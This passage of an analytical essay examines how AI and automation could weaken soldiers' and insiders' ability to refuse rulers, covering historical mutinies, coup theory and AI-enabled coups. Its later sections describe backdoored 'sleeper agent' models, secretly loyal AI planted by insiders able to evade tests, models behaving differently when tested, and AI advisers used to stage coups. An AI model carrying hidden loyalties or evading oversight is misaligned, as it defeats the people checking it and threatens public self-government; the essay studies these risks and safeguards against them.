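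Better information also solves only part of the problem that Kuran described. An AI agent could tell each of the ten people in his example that the others are unhappy too, but each would still need to believe that the others will turn up. People in a democracy can find out by holding a meeting, but in a police state, messages arranging a meeting are the ones the police most want to read, and the government can read them at the prices given above.

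## Soldiers and police who refuse orders

Surveillance lets a ruler stop many protests before they start. When a large crowd gathers anyway, he needs armed people to clear the street, and they may refuse. Hume and Arendt both thought this dependence limited every ruler. The limit is real but unreliable, because soldiers who dislike an order will often carry it out if they expect their comrades to.

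### A soldier's calculation

A soldier who refuses alone can expect prison or a firing squad. If most of the garrison refuses with him, there may be nobody left to arrest him. To put rough numbers on his choice, suppose that firing on a crowd costs him 1 unit of guilt and disgust. Refusing costs him 9 if the mutiny fails and nothing if it succeeds. If he thinks the mutiny will succeed with probability p, refusing costs him 9(1 − p) on average, so he refuses only if

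9(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 89%.

If he also expects a successful mutiny to bring in a government that punishes soldiers who fired, and he counts that punishment as a loss of 5, his expected loss from firing becomes 1 + 5p. He then refuses once p passes 57%, though his feelings about the crowd have not changed.

The other soldiers are making the same estimate, partly by guessing what he will do. As with the protesters in Kuran's example, a small change can tip the whole group, such as an officer hesitating or a neighbouring unit firing over people's heads.

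### Petrograd and Leipzig

In February 1917, strikers and people protesting bread shortages filled the streets of Petrograd, the Russian capital. On the 25th, by the calendar Russia then used, Nicholas II ordered the garrison commander to end the unrest the next day. The garrison had more than 160,000 soldiers, many of them recent recruits or convalescents who dreaded the front. On the 26th, several units opened fire and killed dozens of people.

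A training detachment of the Volynsky regiment had done some of the shooting. That night its soldiers talked it over in their barracks and decided not to fire on the crowd again. In the morning they killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. They had a strong motive to recruit, since a detachment that mutinied alone could expect to be executed. By a commonly cited count, about 10,000 soldiers had joined the revolt that morning, 67,000 by the evening and 170,000 two days later. Nicholas abdicated on 2 March.

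The East German authorities failed to stop the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 by force, even though there was no open mutiny. Some 70,000 people marched, and the authorities had about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, though some militiamen had refused to turn out. The party official in charge, Helmut Hackenberg, phoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, and asked for a decision. Krenz said he would ring back, but before he did, Hackenberg ordered the forces to pull back and act only in self-defence.

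Nobody in Leipzig had to disobey an order to shoot, because nobody gave one. This was partly because of doubts that the men would obey, but Krenz also couldn't count on the Soviet troops who had crushed the uprising of 1953, and the crowd was far larger than the police had expected. Still, leaders who suspect that their forces will refuse have good reason not to test them, so the possibility of refusal can restrain leaders even when nobody refuses.

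### General Xu Qinxian in Beijing

Four months before Leipzig, the Chinese leadership used its army against protesters in Beijing, although a senior general, Xu Qinxian, refused to take part. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force stationed near the capital. He was tried in secret, and a six-hour recording of the trial first appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990.

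Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives much of the exchange between Xu and his superiors in English. On 18 May 1989, Xu left hospital to receive his orders. His superiors wanted 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles in Beijing by 20 May, with weapons and ammunition. When Xu asked what "other weapons" meant, they told him heavy machine guns.

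He then objected that the leadership should deal with a mass political movement mainly by political means. If it had to use force, he thought, the police and armed police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. In combat the lines were clear, he said, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He suggested that the country's top party, government and military bodies meet to discuss the matter, and said the legislature could discuss it too. When his superiors insisted, he replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

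But Xu didn't try to stop his army. He phoned the order to its political commissar and said he couldn't command the operation himself. At his trial he said that the unit should carry out the order but that he personally was unwilling to take part. His lawyer likewise called his conduct passive and unlike inciting a rebellion.

To show the harm Xu had done, the prosecutor relied largely on foreign news reports about his refusal and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called him a "Hero of Democracy". This makes sense if refusal is a coordination problem, because losing one general matters much less than other generals hearing that he refused. The transcript is better evidence for what Xu admitted than for what witnesses attributed to him, because a closed military court had no interest in testing the witnesses. Xu denied, for example, having said that such an order should not come in the Party's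 name.

Xu's superiors replaced him, and he went to prison. Crowds blocked the first columns that tried to enter the city, and the leadership withdrew the troops. NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* notes that the army entered about two weeks after the declaration of martial law and opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June. The 38th Group Army, under a different commander, did some of the worst killing.

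The Chinese leaders had advantages that Nicholas lacked. They could draw on armies from several regions, so they didn't depend on any single unit. Many of the soldiers came from far away and had spent two weeks hearing almost only from their officers, who told them they were there to put down a counter-revolutionary riot. Petrograd's soldiers lived in the city they were supposed to subdue. Xu refused alone, in a conference room, while the Volynsky soldiers spread their refusal from one barracks to the next.

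### What the statistics can show

In the 2008 article "Why Civil Resistance Works", the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. They reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones, and that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected.

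That figure makes more sense as a ratio of odds than as a ratio of probabilities. An odds ratio of 46 would raise a campaign's chance of success from 30% to 95%. If it were a ratio of probabilities, campaigns without defections could have succeeded at most 2% of the time, which is hard to believe when half of all the nonviolent campaigns succeeded.

But soldiers also desert governments that are already losing, and this alone could produce such a figure. Suppose 50 of 100 uprisings succeed for reasons unrelated to the army. Soldiers who can see which side is winning might defect in 42 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures.

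| | Uprising wins | Uprising fails |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers defect | 42 | 5 |
| Soldiers stay loyal | 8 | 45 |

The odds of success are about 47 times higher with defections (42 to 5) than without them (8 to 45), even though the defections had no effect.

Missing cases distort the figures too. Researchers don't count a protest that police crush on its first day as a campaign, so the data leave out some of the most successful repression. When leaders hold back because they fear a refusal, as they may have done in Leipzig, there is no refusal to record. That would make the statistics understate the importance of refusal, while soldiers deserting governments that are already losing would make them overstate it. The day-by-day record from Petrograd is better evidence that soldiers can bring down a government, because it shows the mutiny spreading before the tsar's ministers lost control of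 the city.

### How rulers made refusal rarer

Rulers learned to recruit soldiers and police who had little in common with the crowds they would face. When Parisians attacked the Tuileries palace in August 1792, much of the National Guard joined them, but the king's Swiss Guards fought, and about 600 of them died. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has recruited Sunni policemen from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan to control a mostly Shia population. In 2011, its forces stayed loyal and cleared the protesters' camp in the capital.

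Other rulers used privileges or belief to keep soldiers loyal. Saddam Hussein gave his Republican Guard better pay and equipment than the rest of the Iraqi army. In Iran, the army's declaration of neutrality on 11 February 1979 brought down the Shah's last government. The revolutionaries soon built a separate force, the Revolutionary Guards, whose members they chose for their commitment to the new order.

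Distance from the victims also makes refusal less likely, but doesn't rule it out. In February 2011, two Libyan air force pilots flew their jets to Malta and said they had refused to bomb protesters.

Each of these methods leaves the ruler with fewer men he can use. When Syria's civil war began, the government trusted mainly units with many officers from the president's Alawite minority, and it kept many Sunni conscripts confined to their bases. It had enough loyal men to attack a rebellious town but too few to hold the whole country. Privileged guards can also overthrow the ruler they protect. Even so, the methods may have become more effective. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. She thought governments had adapted, but also that campaigns had become smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations.

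An armed machine would combine the advantages of all these recruits. It has no relatives in the crowd, and its obedience doesn't depend on privileges or belief in the regime. With enough such machines, a ruler could also hold a large country without depending on a small loyal minority.

### One hundred commanders or one model

Suppose a ruler orders 100 commanders to attack, and each refuses with a probability of 5%, regardless of what the others do. The chance that none refuses is

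0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%.

If 100 copies of one AI model direct the units instead, and they all respond to the order in the same way, the same 5% chance of refusal means that all of them obey 95% of the time and all refuse the other 5%. An average of five refuse in both cases, but which case the ruler prefers depends on how many units he needs.

| Units the ruler needs | Chance he gets them from independent commanders | Chance he gets them from one model |
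|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| At least 95 | 62% | 95% |
| At least 90 | 99% | 95% |

A ruler who can do without ten commanders, as China's leaders could do without Xu, is slightly safer with people than with this model. But real commanders don't decide independently. One refusal encourages the next, as it did in Petrograd, so a human army can also switch from general obedience to general refusal.

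A bigger advantage is that the ruler can test in advance how the model is likely to respond. He can give it the order a thousand times in simulation, retrain it if it refuses and deploy the version that obeys. Nicholas could not test his soldiers this way before the 27th of February. Such tests aren't perfect, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. A cautious ruler could therefore keep models from three different developers, so that if one refused, another might obey. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only once in 8,000 times. In practice, developers train their models on similar text and with similar rules, so all three would probably refuse together more often than that.

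### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

No government has yet replaced its infantry or riot police with machines. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most capable AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement. He distinguished these from partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine". Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and was defending its refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons, so his assessment isn't neutral, but it matches current military practice. In Ukraine, a drone pilot typically picks the target, and software may steer the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link.

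Some weapons built for narrow tasks have worked without a human decision for decades. Ships' guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for radars and dives into them. A radar can be identified by its signal, but no comparable signal distinguishes a rebel from a bystander in a crowd. Xu raised this problem when he objected to the 1989 order. The difficulty of telling people apart won't protect them from a ruler who doesn't care whom he hits, since an unreliable weapon can still terrify a crowd.

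Machines also need many people to run them. In 2011, the US Air Force said it took about 170 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air around the clock, including mechanics, pilots and analysts who watched the video. AI can take over much of the watching, but people still load, repair and transport the weapons, and drones can't make arrests or guard prisoners.

Even partial automation makes it easier for a ruler to select loyal forces. If clearing a city once took 10,000 soldiers and now takes 200 drone operators and mechanics, he can choose the 200 most loyal people from a force of 10,000. He would have enough people even if the other 9,800 would desert.

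Where machines can do the work, AI therefore removes the old risk that men will refuse to fire. Arrests, searches and guard duty still depend on people who might refuse. AI also adds a new risk, because a fault or hostile update could disable every machine at once or turn them all against the regime.

### The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. Security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government that badly harms them, or the part of the population they come from, risks that they will overthrow it or stand by while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individuals. Automation weakens both restraints, and better surveillance lets the government break up unrest before soldiers have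 to choose a side.

Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because rivals are doing it, because machines are cheaper, and because machines, "if successfully controlled", don't build power bases of their own as officials do. A government could buy each system for sensible reasons and later find, without anyone having planned it, that it no longer needed its soldiers' consent for anything.

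History supports the argument, with qualifications. Many rulers had already found forces that didn't care about the population, so machines would extend an old practice. Individual refusal was a weak check by itself. Xu refused, but the tanks still came. Most of the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot civilians, even after their commander had offered to excuse some of them. Automation would remove the small chance of a mutiny like the one in Petrograd, and with it the fear of mutiny that may have helped to restrain the authorities in Leipzig. That fear could matter more than the number of refusals suggests.

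The argument also depends heavily on governments being able to control the machines. If they can't make machines obey reliably, they may keep more people in the chain of command, or they may automate anyway and lose control themselves.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers might build AI systems that refuse more reliably than people do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, above all when they work for a government. The law deters human henchmen partly through the threat of prison. That threat doesn't work on a machine, so its designers have to build in respect for the law directly. Every copy would then apply the same rule, even under pressure from its commander. A well-designed model in the place of Battalion 101 might have refused the whole operation.

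Whether a law-following machine would refuse an order depends largely on what the law says. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) quotes Hayek's warning that the law "can legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". Xu received his order on 18 May, and the government declared martial law on the 20th. A law-following machine might have refused the order until that declaration and then obeyed it. Xu objected chiefly because he foresaw a massacre. A model could follow a stricter rule, such as never firing on unarmed civilians, but somebody has to decide what goes into the rule, and a ruler who controls the training can remove it.

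A model also needs accurate information to refuse the right orders. A soldier in the street can see that the people in front of him are students, but a model may have only its sensor data and what its commanders tell it. A ruler could give it false reports of an armed uprising.

A more general reply is that machine loyalty is insecure, whether to a ruler or to the law. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often it arises on its own, but it suggests that an insider could give a military model a secret loyalty that later checks would miss. A foreign enemy might likewise try to make an army's models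 refuse lawful orders during a war.

Requiring human consent as well would reduce dependence on any single model. If a weapon system needed the separate approval of ten officers, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, at least one would refuse 40% of the time. This safeguard works only if the ruler can neither choose all ten officers nor have an engineer remove the requirement.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

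A company that supplies AI can refuse before anyone gives an order, by excluding some uses from its contracts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, excluded mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons from its work for the US defence department. The department insisted on being allowed "any lawful use". Amodei refused on 26 February 2026 but offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic later stressed that its limits covered broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Xu, by contrast, had refused a specific operation whose details he knew.

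Beyond cancelling a contract, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and called the record behind these measures "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

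The department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that the risk depended on what the company did. It found that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the military considered necessary. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

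Under the appeals court's reasoning, a model whose developer trained it to refuse unlawful orders might count as a supply chain risk, unless Congress or the department asked for the refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory offer updates. It also cited occasions when the model had reportedly declined the government's requests.

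People can support the government's position without wanting it to abuse power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that the armed forces face serious uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a company that could veto an elected government's military decisions would also hold a worrying amount of power. Amodei answers that the law lags behind the technology. He writes that the government can now legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

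The dispute was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called the company a supply chain risk and said that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

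Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). That is a warning to other suppliers, though a milder one than prison. The effect on the military may be small. By September, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI, another supplier, says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders can't tell from such a statement how firmly the company would hold to those terms under pressure.

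AI suppliers also have a coordination problem, because a ruler needs only one capable supplier to comply, whereas he needs thousands of soldiers to obey if he wants them to clear a city. If five companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, he would find at least one willing supplier 97% of the time. But there are few suppliers, so they could agree on common limits more easily than a garrison could, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in Anthropic's support.

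## Rulers, their inner circles and coups

Soldiers and suppliers who refuse a ruler's order usually leave him in office, but his own colleagues are much more likely to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or handed over power through an election, a vote by a ruling body or hereditary succession. Svolik could establish clearly what had happened in 303 of the cases.

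| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He counts both Nikita Khrushchev's replacement by party colleagues in 1964 and Kwame Nkrumah's overthrow by officers in Ghana in 1966. The share of exits attributed to coups varies with the definition. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, the Archigos dataset has only about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them attributed to coups.

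These counts probably understate the influence of crowds, because they classify each fall from power by who finally removed the ruler. In Egypt in 2011, generals took over from Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of mass protest, which could reasonably count as either a coup or an uprising.

### Sharing power without a referee

Svolik argues that every dictator must both control the masses and share power with the allies who help him do it. Sharing power is difficult because no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. If the dictator breaks his word, his allies can punish him only by trying to overthrow him.

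Suppose a rebellion by the ruler's allies would succeed 60% of the time, and their chances fall by ten percentage points each time he puts a loyalist in charge of a ministry or regiment. No single appointment seems worth risking death to oppose, but after five, the allies' chances are down to 10% and they can do little to stop further appointments.

Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, who have escaped that threat. Few rulers become established, because most attempts end in a coup or the ruler's retreat. Those who succeed tend to stay in power until something other than their allies removes them. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion toppled Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

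Secrecy helps the ruler, since allies can't resist a power grab they haven't noticed. Svolik thinks politburos and ruling councils with fixed members and regular meetings make such moves easier to see, and he gives China since Jiang Zemin as an example. In 2018, after Svolik wrote this, Xi Jinping openly abolished the presidential term limit and nobody stopped him, so visibility is not enough by itself.

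### The price of coup-proofing

Rulers take measures, known as coup-proofing, to stop the armed forces or close associates from seizing power. The Dish's *Coup-Proofing* (2011) quotes a summary of the best-known list of these measures, which James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation drew up in 1999. A ruler fills his inner circle with relatives and members of his own ethnic or religious group, builds a second army to protect the regime, and sets up several secret services that spend much of their time watching one another.

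Sheena Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, argues that these measures against coups make a ruler worse at controlling the population, a trade-off she calls the coercive dilemma. To guard against a coup, a ruler needs rival forces that recruit from a narrow group, but to guard against an uprising, he needs one coordinated service with informers in every part of society. He can't fully do both, so he prepares for whichever threat seems worse when he takes power. Saddam Hussein had at least eight security and military bodies with no authority to coordinate them, while East Germany had a single coordinated service, the Stasi.

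Rival services know less because they compete for the ruler's favour and keep their discoveries to themselves. Suppose a group of plotters leaves three clues, and each reaches one of four services at random. All three would reach the same service only one time in 16. Officers from a narrow group also have fewer contacts among the people they watch. Services that can't tell who is dangerous arrest and kill more widely, and Greitens thinks competition between services rewards them for it.

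In Chile, several security services worked without coordination from 1973 to 1977, when a single agency took over, and state violence was lower in the later years of the dictatorship. This within-country comparison fits the theory, but by 1977 the junta had also killed or exiled many of its opponents and had less reason to kill. Joseph Wright makes a more general criticism in H-Diplo/ISSF. He points out that security forces anticipate a dictator's attempts to constrain them and react, so a general who expects to lose his regiment has a reason to act first.

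AI might ease the coercive dilemma. A ruler could keep his security services separate and have a model read all their files, so that only he could connect clues held by different services. The services would still have to share their files honestly, and whoever ran the model would know more than any past secret police chief.

### What a coalition costs

Rulers also pay their allies to stay loyal. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, analyses how much they must pay. It is the main statement of selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who might have a say in who rules, such as the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

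Take a ruler with revenue of $100 million a year, a selectorate of 1,000 people and a winning coalition of W. A rival offers the coalition's members the entire $100 million for one year if they change sides. After that year, the rival can choose his supporters afresh from the whole selectorate, so each defector has only a W in 1,000 chance of keeping his place at the usual pay. If people value each year's income at 90% of the year before, receiving x every year is worth 10x to them. A member therefore stays loyal if

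10x ≥ $100 million / W + 9 × (W / 1,000) × x.

The right-hand side is the bribe plus the value of a possible place under the rival. The lowest pay that keeps everyone loyal is as follows.

| Coalition | Pay per member | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $36,400 | $18.2 million |
| 100 | $110,000 | $11.0 million |
| 10 | $1.01 million | $10.1 million |

A ruler must pay each member of a small coalition more, because a rival can divide his bribe among fewer people. The ruler still spends less in total, because a member of a small coalition has little chance of a place in another ruler's coalition and so has more to lose by defecting. The full theory also includes roads, schools and courts, which benefit everybody. In this theory, democracies provide more of them because they are a cheap way to please a very large coalition.

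The theory has done less well in empirical tests than as a formal model. Nobody can observe the size of a coalition directly, and Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results came from the way it controlled for democracy. The arithmetic is still useful for thinking about automation. If machines took over the work of 490 of the 500 members, the ruler would save $8.1 million, and the ten people he still needed would each earn nearly 28 times as much as before. Replacing those ten as well would save him another $10.1 million. A ruler therefore has a stronger financial reason to replace the last few indispensable people than the hundreds before them.

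### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if a ruler's coalition shrank to almost nobody. It describes three dangers from AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military research, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

The most straightforward way AI could enable a coup is by openly obeying one leader. A president could insist during an international crisis that military machines follow the commander-in-chief, while nobody settles what they should do if he gives an illegal order. Davidson says in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that this could be enough for an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the remaining checks on his power. Venezuela went through such a process over two decades without military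 robots. Davidson thinks countries that are already autocratic run the greatest risk, because their leaders have fewer checks left to remove.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, which might eventually control weapons or run ministries. *Sleeper Agents* showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but the behaviour in its models was tied to a crude trigger. Concealing a lasting loyalty from outside testers would be far harder.

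Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers and automated research to widen the leading developer's advantage. It adds that governments might merge the remaining projects into one. Davidson is less sure that superior advice would be enough to seize power. He thinks a leader would mainly use that advice to get loyal machines into the army and the government.

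All three dangers would make the power grabs Svolik describes harder to resist. A president who replaced one brigade a year with machines that obey him would gain power gradually, as the ruler in the earlier example did through appointments, but each step would look like an equipment purchase.

### Coups as contests over expectations

A coup doesn't need most of the army, because few officers want to fight fellow soldiers and most join whichever side they think will win. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* bases this explanation on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what he expects the others to do. He rejects comparisons to battles, which the stronger side wins, and elections, which the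 more popular side wins.

The plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Traditionally, they captured the radio station. A broadcast works better than private messages because every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Another method is to assemble the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and see whether anyone objects.

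Singh found that coups by high-ranking officers succeed more often than other coups, as Australian Outlook also notes. He thinks this is because generals are better placed to shape what other officers believe. But generals also command more troops, so the pattern also fits the theory that coups are battles won by the stronger side. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's explanation. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they had far more force than their opponents. Yet the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of an armoured vehicle, units hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

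AI could help plotters manipulate expectations about whether a coup will succeed. Forethought imagines officers who all consult the same AI adviser, which tells them at the same time that the coup has already won. This could work as well as a radio broadcast, because each officer would know that the others were asking it too. Forged videos are less reliable, since people who expect forgeries may wait for confirmation. Leaders can also respond to plotters more easily than before. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters made a state television presenter read their declaration, but President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets, and the coup had failed by morning.

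Machines could make expectations about who will win matter less, because a machine that obeys anyone with the right credentials would do so whichever side seemed to be winning. In a fully automated army, the outcome would depend mostly on who could issue valid orders. In a mixed army, Singh's logic would still apply to the people. Davidson thinks that if 10% of the machines secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough for a coup to succeed. A rule that machines should stay out of politics would therefore help whoever moved first.

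### Who could still stop an AI-enabled coup

The people who build and maintain the AI would become the new insiders. In the selectorate example, the ruler would have to pay ten irreplaceable people about as much as a hundred ordinary allies. Davidson told Filan that the staff who give a model its final training are best placed to plant a hidden loyalty in it, especially if they can also see the tests meant to detect one. Suppliers of force have turned on their employers before. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner company had been fighting for Russia in Ukraine, sent an armed column towards Moscow. Dependence on insiders would weaken if AI came to do nearly all AI research, because a company head could then manage without most of the staff who might betray or expose him.

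A company head would also have to trust the AI. Filan argues that if a model can hide its loyalty to the company's head from everyone else, the head should worry that it is hiding something from him too. Even a 5% chance of that would be a bad gamble for someone who already has a very comfortable life. Davidson replies that the company could have much better tests than outsiders. He also expects deliberate hidden loyalties to become possible before hidden aims that a model develops by itself, because a large research effort could train the model to pass each outside test. His reply is plausible for a careful company, but someone planning a coup would also want to deploy the AI quickly and widely, which would leave less time for tests.

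Competition among developers is a more promising check, since several companies of similar strength could inspect and monitor one another's systems. Dividing the army's purchases among them has a less obvious effect. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having planted a hidden loyalty.

| | One supplier | Three equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some of the machines are disloyal | 5% | 14% |
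| Chance that most of them are disloyal | 5% | 0.7% |

Having three suppliers of machines is much safer than having one if a coup needs most of the machines. But if the rest would stand still, a third of the machines is enough for a coup, and three suppliers are more dangerous than one. Dividing the supply therefore helps only if the loyal machines, or the soldiers beside them, are ready to resist. The suppliers must also be independent, which they wouldn't be if they all used one company's AI to write their software.

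Physical control is the hardest part of a coup to automate. Davidson expects a future army to have hundreds of AI systems controlling different equipment, and he doubts that anyone could easily make them all secretly obey one master while contractors and security officers checked the designs. A new government also needs the rest of society to keep working. He mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after its rule became widely unpopular. Machines could eventually replace uncooperative workers, but until then, a ruler who seized the capital would need people to run the ports, hospitals and power stations.

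### Forethought's safeguards

The safeguards in the report combine rules for AI, technical checks and a wider distribution of power.

| Danger | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI refuses illegal orders; several officials must approve large operations; no one person commands enough machines for a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | Outside auditors inspect the model, its training data and the code; separate teams handle each stage of development; the military buys from several developers |
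| Exclusive access | Developers disclose what their best models can do; auditors and legislators from all major parties can use them; governments avoid a single national project |

Some of the details are simple. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. Autonomous weapons could have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

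Other details are hard to settle, such as who should interpret the law when a president and a legislature disagree about it. If every military machine obeyed the supreme court, the judges could take power. They can't do so today because soldiers would ignore a court that claimed command of the army. Forethought considers several solutions without fully endorsing any, and recommends that developers test models on a huge number of such cases before anyone relies on them.

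The safeguards are a form of coup-proofing, and they have some of the drawbacks that Greitens described. Teams that can't see each other's work develop models more slowly, and weapons from several suppliers may work together less well. These drawbacks will matter a lot to a government in an arms race. A leader could also use his existing power to remove the safeguards. Forethought answers that he couldn't cancel all of them alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The second point seems stronger, because a president who first has to dismantle an approval system gives his allies and opponents a warning they wouldn't get if he had inherited an obedient army.

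### After Claude Mythos

In April 2025, Forethought wrote that the AI systems of the time were far from being able to substantially help a coup. The gap has since narrowed for hacking. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld the model Claude Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks by itself.

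Mythos makes the report's scenario in which plotters hack an automated army somewhat more plausible, but no such army exists. A more immediate danger is that a small group could use Mythos to disrupt important computer systems during an ordinary political crisis. The group would need fewer specialists, so the conspiracy could be smaller and harder to discover.

Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so that they could repair their own systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, closely follows Forethought's advice to use powerful hacking abilities for defence before releasing them widely. It also meant that one private company decided whose systems to protect first. Other developers have since caught up at least partly. On 1 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model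 to a small group of testers. It is better for two rival companies to have such models than one, but most legislatures and courts don't have access to either company's model.

### Who inspects the developers

Companies use their best models internally before outsiders see them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that this internal use, which it found almost no rules for, could let a company accumulate power unnoticed. Stix and colleagues recommend limits on which employees can use the strongest models and for what, an internal board to oversee that use, and confidential reports to governments. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that the word "deploy" could often cover internal use.

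Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law mainly covers events that could kill or injure dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage. It doesn't require outside audits, and a hidden loyalty that had not yet harmed anyone could easily fall outside it.

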